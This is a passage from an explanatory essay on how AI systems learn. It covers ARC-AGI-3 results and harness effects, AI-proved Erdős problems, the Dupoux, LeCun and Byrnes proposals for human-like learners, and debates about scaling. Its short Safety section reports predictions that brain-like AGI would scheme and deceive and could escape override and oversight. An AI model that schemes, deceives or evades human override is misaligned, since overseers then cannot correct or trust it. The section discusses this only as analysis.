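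To play well, an agent has to try things, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. Each new level keeps the rules of the earlier ones and adds objects or restrictions, so the agent also has to remember what it has learned.

The scoring rewards learning from little experience. At launch, it compared an agent's actions with those of the second-best of ten people playing for the first time, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The score for a completed level was

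(human actions / AI actions)²

up to a maximum of 1. An agent that needed 100 actions where the person needed 10 therefore got 1 percent, not 10. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more. The rules have since become somewhat more generous. *VISTA* (2026), a study of a harness for the games, reports that an agent can now get up to 115 percent for a level it completes in fewer actions than the human baseline.

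Only moves in the game count as actions. An agent can think for any length of time before each move, so the score measures how much experience the agent needs (Chollet's E), not how much computing it uses.

### From below 1 percent to 99.9 percent

People solved all 135 games, but the best score by a leading model at launch was 0.37 percent, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. GPT-5.5 then scored 0.43 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent.

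GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in September with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter, a harness that uses the developer's own features for managing context. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores at six settings for how much it reasons before answering. ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, maintains the tests.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
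|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. OpenAI had found the reason two months earlier, when it looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. According to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work the game out again from a list of past moves and its own brief notes. The harness also started deleting the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters.

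OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and had the model summarise old material instead of losing it. The model's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote only a sixth as much. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48 percent. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra found a similar effect.

Oddly, the table also shows that Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little when it used the standard harness. Perhaps it put more of its thinking into its visible notes, which that harness keeps.

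The Provider Adapter doesn't give Astra any hints about the games. Harnesses that give hints can produce impressive scores that mean very little. In one test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 used a handmade harness and scored 97.1 percent on a game the harness's makers knew, but zero on one they didn't. Chollet rules out harnesses built for the test but accepts general settings available to every customer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

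ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models on equal terms, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because people don't forget their reasoning after every move. Many news reports mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, even though the two models used different harnesses (The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*).

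### What Astra's score shows

ARC Prize had expected people to need fewer actions than AI systems even after the systems learned to finish the games. It tested about 500 members of the public, who were not chosen for their skill at puzzles, and used the median number of actions among those who completed each level as the human baseline. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average.

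Its notes help explain how. Astra recorded the rules it discovered and invented a shorthand for each game, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for mechanisms of different colours. When its harness let it run code, it wrote software for individual games. For a maze with guards and patrols, it first wrote a route-finding program, then added rules for combat and for predicting the patrols, and checked the predictions against what happened.

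So an LLM with fixed weights can build a working model of a small unfamiliar world and use it to plan. Most of the test games were never public, so this is strong evidence that LLMs can do more than repeat solutions they have seen. But the LLM learned each game entirely from its context window.

Astra's learning efficiency is harder to judge by Chollet's full definition, because it needed little experience inside each game but started with an unknown amount of relevant knowledge. It was presumably trained on a great deal of text about games, and OpenAI may have trained it on similar games. The human players also knew about games, but had learned from far less data.

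Some of the early failures may have had little to do with learning. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five of the public games as short strings of text to reduce the need for visual and spatial reasoning. In these versions, people no longer needed fewer steps than LLMs, as they usually do. The new games weren't exact copies, because some of the original puzzles are spatial by nature, but the result suggests that LLMs struggled partly because they had trouble perceiving the games.

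ARC Prize calls Astra's result "a noticeable step-function change" in what leading models can do, but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. The games are small, their rules never change and involve no chance, and each has a definite goal. The shipping company's customers are much less predictable, and nobody can tell its programmer when her work is finished.

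### Open problems under a fixed budget

Unsolved mathematics problems test models differently because no complete solution exists for a model to copy. However, AI companies usually announce their successes without saying how many problems they tried, how much they spent or how much mathematicians helped. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom set up a test that controls for all three. Bloom, who had corrected OpenAI in 2025, chose 68 conjectures still open in August 2026 that he considered among the most interesting and difficult on his website. If a person solved any of them, the solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

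The models had to write each proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. They had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours. They could use mathematical software and an offline library of papers but had no human help. Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

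Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, and it solved three more. This cost over $220,000 in total. Astra made another 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures without solving any. Some of its successes were reliable, such as a disproof it found in all six attempts. The score may understate Astra's mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and then use up its budget while translating it into Lean.

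One of the extra solutions settled a question that Erdős first asked in 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of numbers has a different total. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is smaller. Doubling from 1 gives a set of n numbers whose largest is 2ⁿ⁻¹, or half of 2ⁿ. Mathematicians had found large sets whose largest number is only about 22 percent of 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that this share could never fall below some fixed value above zero. Astra disproved this by showing that the share can be as small as you like for large enough sets.

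Astra did this by building a series of matrices (grids of numbers) with particular properties and turning them into sets. Bloom found the argument more natural when he restated it in terms of lattices, which are regular arrangements of points. Matrices and lattices are both standard tools, so this looks like a new combination of known ideas, though one that no one had found in 95 years.

Adamczewski and Bloom expect that a solution to one of these problems would very probably contain important new ideas, but they add that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to an existing method that everyone had missed. Experts will need time to study the proofs before they can tell how new the ideas are.

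### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them written by a model it had not released. They cover 372 groups of related results, and OpenAI chose them from the model's work on about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. They include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in theoretical computer science. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

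The release solved many of the FrontierMath Erdős problems at once. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the test's official page, reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October. This count includes solutions from anyone, with any budget, so it isn't comparable with Astra's two. Still, a quarter of the problems, which Bloom had picked in August for their difficulty, were solved within about three months.

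Many of the other results remain uncertain. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on it, and revised 14 more (Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026)). In late November, about 42 percent of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most results to be right or fixable but thinks some proofs without a Lean version will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

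A Lean proof shows that a statement is true, but not that it matters or that anyone can learn from the proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory, and considered only seven relevant. Just one had been checked in Lean. Another mathematician found the paper on one of his favourite problems so hard to follow that he would have thrown it "straight into the bin" as a journal editor, according to a colleague's article, *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026).

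Unreadable proofs make novelty especially hard to judge, because a new concept is useful mainly when other people can apply it elsewhere. If a proof contains a new concept that no one can find, mathematicians gain little beyond the result itself. That may change as experts rewrite the proofs, which Bloom has begun to do with Astra's.

Even on a sceptical reading, the release contains many verified answers to mathematical questions that people had tried and failed to answer. The earlier studies of small models trained with RL found that the models combined old skills in new ways but showed little sign of new methods. The mathematical results show that such combinations can be enough to solve problems that people had not.

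### Finding the right question

Bloom supplied the questions in the FrontierMath test. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that finding a good question is often the harder part of research, and that Erdős was as famous for his questions as for his theorems. Some mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model came up with some of its own questions, because a few were so specific that they doubted anyone at the company would have thought of them. OpenAI didn't respond when Scientific American asked about this.

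Research is harder to test when no program can check the result. One possible test would be to give agents the question behind an unpublished paper, so they couldn't look up what the researchers did, and have those researchers judge the results. An agent could do all the engineering well and still fail it.

The ARC games show an agent whether it has reached the goal, and Lean checks whether its proof is valid. In open-ended research, the agent has to judge for itself whether an experiment answers the question. Models seemed to lack this kind of judgement when METR asked them to design evaluations.

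### Can a fixed network form a new concept?

Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, thinks LLMs will never come up with truly new ideas by themselves. He described them to the publication Transformer as "a very, very dense net". In his view, more data and more weights make the net denser but always leave some holes. He believes the human mind keeps a graph of concepts that it can add to, whereas a trained LLM can only recombine what its fixed weights already hold. His company, Unreasonable Labs, therefore combines LLMs with symbolic AI, which represents concepts and their relations explicitly so that a program can change them after training.

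The company's main example is a design problem in which an engineer asked its system for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, three properties that rarely go together. By the company's account, the system suggested a layered lattice covered in scales, like a butterfly's wing, and the design worked.

Transformer's journalist and her editor gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary LLM. It produced files for printing something similar. The files looked passable to them, but they admit they aren't experts, and they don't report testing a printed sheet. Scientists had also spent decades publishing papers on lattices inspired by butterfly wings. The example therefore doesn't show that Cao's system formed a new concept or can do something an LLM can't.

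Cao's argument about fixed weights is also weaker than it sounds, because a fixed set of rules can have unlimited consequences, as the axioms of arithmetic do. An LLM can also write down a new idea and use it later in the same task, as Astra did on a small scale when it invented notation for each game. Cao could reply that Astra's notation only named concepts it already had, such as rotation and length. He could also say that a really new concept has to change how a system interprets everything else, which is close to Byrnes's argument about a century in a sealed data centre. Neither the games nor the proofs test this second claim, because each task ends within hours or days and the next one starts from the same weights.

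A more direct test would be to train an LLM only on text from before some concept existed and see whether it came up with the concept from the evidence available at the time. The concept could be entropy, for example, which the physicist Rudolf Clausius named in 1865. But the LLM might fail only for lack of data, because far less text survives from before 1865 than today's LLMs need to become good at physics.

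## How would a system designed for human-like learning work?

Developers choose what an LLM reads and when its weights change. Dupoux and colleagues propose a system that would make these choices itself. In their design, System A learns by observing, System B learns by acting, and System M decides what to learn from and which of the other two should be learning.

### Systems A, B and M

System A builds a model of the world from what the learner sees and hears. For example, babies can tell monkey faces apart as well as human ones at six months, but by nine months they have specialised in human faces. LLM pretraining is the same kind of learning, but from text alone. System A can learn a lot from large amounts of data, but it can't determine what data it needs. It also has trouble telling causes from coincidences because it learns only from observation.

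System B learns from the results of its own actions, as a child does when learning to walk. It looks for behaviour that maximises the expected value of

Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)

where sₜ is the state of the world at step t, aₜ is the action taken, and r is the reward. The number γ is slightly less than 1, so rewards count for less the later they arrive. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that comes three steps later is worth 0.73. Silver and Sutton would build mainly on this kind of learning. It can find solutions that nobody has demonstrated, but it usually takes a huge number of attempts, especially for a body with 200 or more independent ways to move.

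The two systems can help each other. System A can predict what an action would do, so System B can rule out some bad actions without trying them. System B can pick up an object and turn it over, which gives System A more to learn from than a single view.

System M handles neither the images nor the movements. It monitors a few simple signals, such as surprise, uncertainty and pain, and uses them to connect or disconnect the other two systems and a memory of past events. Suppose a toddler sees a new toy, a box with a lever that makes a bear pop up:

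1. Another child pushes the lever and shouts, and the bear appears. System A had not predicted this. System M notices the large prediction error, turns the toddler's attention to the box and stores the event in memory.
2. System A learns that the bear follows the lever and the shout, but can't tell which of them caused it.
3. System M lets System B try. The toddler has seen someone else's arm from the outside and has to work out which movements of her own arm would have the same effect. She hits the box, pulls the lever and finally pushes it.
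4. The bear pops up, which rewards System B. She hadn't shouted, so System A now has good evidence that the lever was the cause.
5. Her father points at the lever and says "gently". System M treats pointing and speech directed at her as signs of something worth learning, and sends them to the other systems.
6. After a dozen bears, System A predicts the toy perfectly and System M moves her on to something else. While she sleeps, it replays the memory with her senses and muscles mostly disconnected, a little like Google's sleep phase for LLMs.

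A robot with cameras and an arm could in principle go through the same steps. Today's robots mostly avoid the problem in step 3 because a person operates the arm and the robot records the correct movements directly.

If System M always directed the toddler's attention to the largest prediction error, she might watch leaves blowing in the wind all day, because she would never learn to predict their movement. A better signal might be how quickly her predictions are improving. Babies seem to prefer things of medium complexity, which fits this idea.

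According to Dupoux and colleagues, engineers do System M's job for an LLM. Some programs already combine observation and action, including DeepMind's MuZero, which learned an internal model of games and used it to plan. But engineers set the training procedure for those programs too. Dupoux and colleagues report no working system with all three parts. They call their design "a blueprint" and say fully autonomous learners with a broad range of skills are probably decades away.

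### An outer process like evolution

The three systems would be hard to start from nothing. System A needs System B to collect useful data, System B needs System A to make sense of it, and System M needs reliable signals from both. Dupoux and colleagues think evolution solved this problem for animals by giving them a good starting point. They propose doing the same for machines with two levels of training:

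1. A set of numbers, φ, plays the role of a genome. It specifies the initial state of Systems A and B and the rules that System M will follow.
2. The learner lives through a simulated life. Systems A and B change as it learns, while System M's rules stay fixed.
3. The outer training program scores the whole life with a fitness function, which measures how well the learner did.
4. The program adjusts φ to produce learners with better scores, and the process starts again.

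People would design only the simulated environments and the fitness function. Everything else, including what to pay attention to and when to explore, would come from the outer process. The researchers suggest starting with simple environments and making them more varied and unpredictable as the learners improve.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Each life gives the outer process only one score, and that process might need millions of lives, each with millions of pieces of data to learn from. Researchers have mostly tried two-level training on much simpler problems.

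Keeping System M's rules fixed for life is also debatable, because people learn how to learn, for example at school. The researchers reply that a fixed controller can still recognise a teacher and pass the lesson on. That explains how a child learns from a lesson, but it explains less clearly how a student discovers that testing herself works better than rereading her notes.

One test they suggest for such a system is how many attempts it needs to learn a new video game. GPT-6 Astra already does very well on a similar measure in ARC-AGI-3, with fixed weights and nothing like System M. Another test is how many hours of exposure a system needs to learn a language as well as a child does. LLMs do much worse on that test, so it would better show whether the new design offers something they lack.

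### Predicting abstract states

System A needs a way to learn from video, which is harder to predict than text. An LLM with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can calculate the probability that each one comes next. But even a tiny image of 64 by 64 pixels, with 256 possible shades of grey for each pixel, could take about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ forms. Video generators avoid listing them all, for example by cutting images into small pieces and predicting those. LeCun thinks this doesn't work very well, as he explained in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google.

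Suppose the shipping company points a camera at a crane lowering a container onto a ship. The container's position a second from now is easy to predict, but the ripples on the water and the gulls overhead are not. A model that must predict every pixel uses much of its capacity on the ripples. LeCun's joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) instead predicts an abstract description of the next frame, which can leave the ripples out. He compares this to the ideal gas law, which predicts the pressure of a gas without tracking its individual molecules.

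A JEPA has two networks. An encoder, E, turns an image into a list of numbers that describes it. A predictor, P, takes that description, and often an action too, and predicts the description of what comes next. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026), which uses a JEPA to plan a robot's movements, trains both networks by minimising the average of

‖P(E(o), a) − E(o′)‖² + λR(E)

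where o is what the robot observes now, a is its action and o′ is what it observes next. The first term is the squared distance between the predicted description and the actual one.

Without the second term, the encoder could describe every image as a list of zeros. The predictor could then also output zeros and always be right, but the descriptions would be useless. Researchers call this collapse. R(E) penalises descriptions that don't vary enough, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Collapse is one reason JEPAs have been difficult to train, and French Tech Journal's *V-JEPA 2.1* calls the training process "notoriously fragile".

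LeCun also uses the planets to show why descriptions matter. From Earth, some planets seem to move backwards at times, which is hard to explain until you describe all the planets as orbiting the sun. But in the earlier experiment on orbits, a transformer predicted planets' positions almost perfectly without learning the law of gravity. Similarly, a JEPA could find a description that is good enough for prediction but leaves out something a planner needs. Training it on actions should help, because its training data then includes the effects of interventions. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, cites a finding that a JEPA's usefulness for planning depends on combining actions with abstract prediction.

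### V-JEPA 2 on a robot arm

In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta tested the idea on robots. They first trained an encoder with about a billion weights on more than a million hours of internet video. The software hid parts of each video, and the model learned to predict descriptions of the missing parts. They then fixed the encoder's weights and trained a predictor with 300 million weights on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. This video had no labels showing what the arm was supposed to do or whether it had succeeded.

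The finished system controls an arm as follows:

1. A person gives it a picture of the goal, such as a cup in a new place. The encoder turns this picture and the current camera image into descriptions.
2. The planning program picks many random sequences of movements, and the predictor estimates where each would lead.
3. The program keeps the sequences that end closest to the goal's description, tries new ones like them, and repeats this several times.
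4. The arm makes only the first movement of the resulting plan. The camera takes a new picture and the program plans again.

The researchers tried this in two labs that did not appear in the training data, with the same type of arm and no further training. In three tests of reaching for a position shown in a picture, the arm got within 4 centimetres every time. It could also grasp and move unfamiliar objects, in tests with ten trials per task. People did some of the planning for these longer jobs. They supplied two extra pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination, and the program switched from one picture to the next after a set number of steps.

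Planning with abstract descriptions was also much faster. *From Generation to Simulation* reports that the system took about 16 seconds per action, compared with about four minutes for a system that generated video of each possible outcome. But 16 seconds is still far too slow for tasks such as catching a falling cup.

V-JEPA 2 trained on 62 hours of robot data, but it had also trained on a million hours of other video. That is about ten times as many hours as a person spends awake by the age of 18. A one-year-old who can pick up a cup has been awake for only about 4,000 hours. The gap in data between V-JEPA 2 and a person is much smaller than the gap in text between an LLM and a person, but V-JEPA 2 can do far less than either a person or an LLM.

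V-JEPA 2's weights are also fixed once training ends, so if the robot arm it controls drops a cup, it doesn't learn to grip the next one differently. It has something like a System A and a planner, but engineers still do the work of System M. A JEPA changes what a system predicts without changing when it learns, so it wouldn't remove the clearest difference between LLMs and a human-like learner.

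Robots built on LLMs have also kept pace. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 percent success rate. This shows that the older approach can do useful physical work, but not which design is better, because sorting known parts in a factory is a different test from handling new objects in an unfamiliar lab.

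### Genie 3 and other simulated worlds

The two-level training that Dupoux and colleagues propose would need realistic simulated worlds that run faster than real time. Google's Genie 3 turns a written description into a photorealistic world that an AI agent can move around in. But the agent can stay for only a few minutes and can't do much more than walk and jump, according to Transformer. A simulated toddler could walk up to the box with the lever but probably couldn't find out how it worked.

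A generated world can also look right without behaving correctly. World Labs, a company that builds similar models, wrote that Genie 3 and one of its own models show only "what a viewer would see, not what is". A city might look perfect from above but fail to behave like a real one when an agent tries to drive through it. An agent trained in such a world could learn things that are false in the real world.

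Newer models have improved on parts of this. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a model that can build a 3D scene from a few photographs and generate up to a minute of high-resolution video. The company reports that the model improves with more training compute. PAN 2, an open model released in Abu Dhabi in November 2026, combines LeCun's approach with Genie's. It first predicts changes in an abstract description of a scene and then turns the description into video, so people can compare its predictions with what actually happens (WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026)). A minute of video may be long enough to practise grasping a cup, but a simulated childhood would have to last much longer.

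### What AMI Labs has published

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to start AMI Labs, which develops world models that make abstract predictions. In March 2026, the company announced that it had raised $1.03 billion, when it had no product or research results of its own, according to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*. AMI Labs says on its website that it wants to build systems with lasting memory that can reason, plan and stay under human control, and that it will publish its research openly. In September, its co-founder Michael Rabbat said the company was still doing research and had no plans to announce products or dates (Cadena 3's *Las empresas de modelos mundiales mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas*).

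The public evidence therefore comes mainly from papers by LeCun and his colleagues:

- VL-JEPA, from December 2025, applies the approach to images and language. With 1.6 billion weights, it reportedly understood images about as well as the best models with 2 billion, while needing only about a third as many decoding operations.
- LeWorldModel is a simpler JEPA that trains its encoder and predictor together from the start, with a penalty to prevent collapse. Researchers at the chip company Arm have already built on it. Achituve, Dikstein and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Latent Capacity for World Models*, report that their version had higher average success rates on visual control tasks.
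- Preprints from late May 2026 supported JEPA's training target in theory but found that current models were still brittle, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026).
- LeCun and Randall Balestriero claimed in October that a small model trained on the right data forms a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times larger, as reported by Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*.

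The October claim is the boldest. If it holds up, it would be evidence that the type of data and training can matter more than size, though LeCun's company has a stake in the answer. But a better picture of the world is only useful if a system can act on it. None of these papers describes a system that chooses its own data or keeps learning after release.

### Byrnes's brain-like AGI

Byrnes also takes the brain as his model, but expects a much simpler and cheaper system. He thinks human intelligence comes mostly from the cortex, which he describes in *Foom & Doom 1* as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random. In his account, other parts of the brain steer it with built-in rewards, such as relief from pain or the pleasure of company. He calls an AI that works this way "brain-like AGI".

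The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with around six layers, which suggests that it uses much the same method for vision, language and planning. Nearly all people have the same basic brain design, and any of them can learn industrial design or how to pilot a new robot. Evolution changed little between chimpanzees and humans, yet humans invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which helped their ancestors survive on the savannah. The description of the brain's learning method also has to fit in the genome, which is fairly small.

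Byrnes guesses that a single gaming GPU, the graphics chip in a home computer, could train such a system from scratch and run it at human speed. He expects training to take about a thousandth of the computing power that LLMs used in 2022. Training Chinchilla, an LLM from that year, took about 6 × 10²³ operations by the 6ND rule, and a thousandth of that is 6 × 10²⁰. A chip that performs 100 trillion operations a second would finish that many in about ten weeks.

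This prediction has very little direct evidence behind it. Byrnes bases it on his own views about what the brain computes, and nobody has built a system that could test it. It also differs sharply from what Dupoux and colleagues expect, partly because they want to search for a good learner by simulating evolution. Even if each simulated life took as little compute as Byrnes thinks, a million of them would take as much as training Chinchilla a thousand times. Byrnes's estimate leaves out the compute for such a search because he expects researchers to discover the algorithm directly.

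### Does the brain show that a simple algorithm exists?

The human brain is a physical system, so it is hard to argue that human-like learning is impossible for a machine. Byrnes goes further and claims that the method is fairly simple and that someone will find it.

The genome sets only a loose limit on how complicated the method could be. Its 750 megabytes could hold a computer program of nearly 19 million lines, at 40 characters a line. Much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain, so the real limit is probably far lower, but even 1 percent of the genome could hold almost 190,000 lines. Cells also do a lot of work in turning genes into a brain, and a programmer would have to replace that work.

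It is also unclear how much of human learning comes from the cortex alone. Dupoux and colleagues emphasise that no animal starts with a random network, because evolution provides structure that guides what the animal learns and when. Byrnes can accept that people inherit rewards and instincts outside the cortex, so they disagree partly about where the inherited structure is. But if evolution tuned those rewards over hundreds of millions of years, finding a good set could be as hard as finding the learning algorithm.

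People also have bodies, childhoods and teachers. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report from a workshop on neuroscience and AI, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) point out that every agreed example of an intelligent agent has a body. They suggest that a body is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. This is weak evidence, because these agents also share traits that intelligence may not require, such as a need for food. Still, brains always learn with a body, so their success doesn't show that a cortex-like algorithm on a chip would learn equally well.

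People had much the same brains for well over 100,000 years before any of them farmed, so farming and rockets depended on language, large populations and knowledge built up over generations as well as on brains. An AI could gain this knowledge faster by reading what people have written, but its achievements would then depend partly on human text, as an LLM's do.

Byrnes responds to the common objection that if a much better algorithm existed, someone would have found it by now. He concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare in profitable technologies, but gives examples such as wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem with a million-dollar prize, which might have a short, elegant proof that nobody has found. This is a good reply to the claim that the algorithm can't exist, but it gives no reason to expect anyone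 to find it soon.

Neuroscience doesn't seem close to an answer. Byrnes writes that there are dozens of contradictory theories about what the layers of the cortex do, and that the simulations based on them are toy models. He takes this as a sign that important discoveries remain, but it is also a sign that they are difficult. He guesses that AGI will probably arrive in 5 to 25 years, though he admits this is very uncertain. The brain is a good reason to think that algorithms much more efficient than today's are possible, but a much weaker reason to think that one is simple, will run on a gaming GPU or will arrive within a particular decade.

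### Combining LLMs with symbols and programs

Other researchers, including Cao, would keep the LLM and add symbolic AI to it. In one example of symbolic AI from the 1970s, researchers asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. The program was easy to understand, but it left out everything the doctors knew but couldn't put into words. In a combined, or neurosymbolic, system, the LLM can handle language and vague ideas while the symbolic program handles the rules.

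Storing knowledge as separate rules outside the LLM's weights could avoid some catastrophic forgetting. The tiny pricing model forgot the price of an ordinary container because both prices depended on the same weight. If the shipping company stored each price as its own rule, changing one wouldn't affect the other. The system could keep learning new rules for years while the LLM's weights stayed fixed. But a person or the LLM would still have to turn experience into rules, which is hard for skills like recognizing when a customer is about to cancel.

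In program search, an LLM suggests changes to a program, another program scores each version, and the best versions go back to the LLM as examples to improve on. DeepMind's FunSearch used this method in 2023 on the mathematical problem of choosing as many points as possible with no three in a line. In eight dimensions, it found a larger set than any mathematicians had found. The method needs an automatic way to score each attempt, as RL with verifiable rewards does, so it works much better for packing containers than for deciding whether to enter a new market.

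Some systems also use a JEPA alongside these methods. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* combines a JEPA with symbolic descriptions so that a robot can plan longer tasks. *GURU* (2026) describes a neurosymbolic system for engineering work that uses a learned world model to detect when satellites change course. These are specialised tools, and people decided what each should learn. They show that world models, rules and LLMs can work together, so a future human-like learner might well include an LLM.

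### Safety

Choi's warning about safety tests done before release would apply fully to a human-like learner, whose weights might change every day for a year at the shipping company. Dupoux and colleagues warn that the more freely a system explores, the harder it is to guarantee that it keeps to its intended goals, and they suggest giving people ways to inspect and override System M. A system that learned only from rewards would also lack the human values that Marblestone thinks LLMs absorb from text. Transformer points out that a badly chosen reward would be far more serious in a hospital than in a boat-racing game. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to be much harder to align with human goals than LLMs, and more likely to scheme and deceive. These are predictions, because nobody has built such a system. LLMs trained heavily with RL may also develop some of the same problems. If Byrnes is also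 right about the gaming GPU, tens of thousands of people and organisations could train a brain-like AGI, and governments couldn't control the technology just by monitoring large data centres.

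## Why might gains from scale leave the differences in place, and would it matter?

While some researchers look for new ways of learning, the largest AI companies keep improving LLMs with more weights, data and computing power, and the models' scores keep rising. Scale might eventually remove the differences if it makes LLMs better at learning, but higher scores don't necessarily show that it does, because scores can also rise when developers train the models on more kinds of task.

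### The argument from coverage

Suppose the shipping company deals with 100 kinds of customs form, and an LLM needs 1,000 worked examples to learn each one. One year the developer buys examples of 40 kinds, and the model completes 40 percent of a test that covers all 100. The next year the developer buys examples of 40 more, and the score rises to 80 percent. The model is now far more useful, but when a government introduces a new form, the model will still need 1,000 examples to learn it.

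The general argument goes as follows:

1. Scaling up a training procedure yields more of what the procedure already produces. More pretraining makes a model better at predicting text, and more RL makes it succeed more often on tasks like those it has practised.
2. Developers can raise a benchmark score by training on more kinds of task, even if each new kind takes as much data as before.
3. So a rising score doesn't by itself show that a model learns more efficiently, or that it could keep learning after release.

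The claim about benchmarks has good support. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* explains that companies can't honestly train on a test itself, but they can pay thousands to millions of dollars for new data that looks practically identical. It adds that when researchers solve a domain, it is usually because they focused on it.

The claim about scaling is easier to dispute. Training LLMs to predict text also made them able to learn from their context windows, so training can produce a new way of learning as a by-product. GPT-6 Astra's results in unfamiliar games suggest that this ability is still improving. The argument is therefore strongest for learning that changes the weights, because that stops at release however large the model is.

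### How fast measured capability has risen

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is roughly

1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s sets how sharply scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the model scores 50 percent. Fitting all the scores together makes it possible to compare models that took different tests.

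Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on the index than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and the paper came out in September 2026, so the gain was at least ten points a year. They also estimate from Epoch's data that the index rises by 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute, or about 15 points for ten times as much compute. By that estimate, a gain of 16 points would take nearly 12 times as much compute with the same methods and data.

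This is fast progress, but Epoch calculates the index C entirely from benchmark scores. A rise in C could therefore come from a model becoming a better learner or from it practising more kinds of benchmark task.

### Patel's account of recent progress

Dwarkesh Patel thinks most of the gains come from broader training data. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he writes that it isn't clear whether LLMs have become much more sample-efficient in the last few years, but that developers have "dramatically widened and improved the data distribution". He includes RL in this, because he sees the model's successful attempts as a kind of extra training data.

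Patel's main evidence is that companies buy expert data separately for each skill. If training on financial reports made a model good at legal ones, companies would have less need to buy data for both. He compares a model trained this way to Frankenstein's monster, stitched together from "a billion grafts".

He also cites Epoch's estimate that open models, whose weights anyone can download, are only about four months behind the best closed ones. Competitors can get data by recording a leading model's answers and training on them (distillation), but they can't get the leader's training tricks or architecture this way. Patel concludes that data must be driving progress, because otherwise catching up would be harder.

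The short lag is weaker evidence than it seems, because the lag would be short even if better algorithms had produced most of the gains. A leading model's answers reflect any better learning algorithm its developer used, so a competitor that trains on them can copy much of the resulting skill without knowing the algorithm. The algorithms themselves may also spread within months, as researchers publish papers and change jobs.

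### Better algorithms or better data?

Algorithms have improved. Cunningham and colleagues report that the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level of prediction error fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. They cite one estimate that better pretraining alone cuts the compute needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds each year, and another that improvements across all stages of training cut it by nine-tenths.

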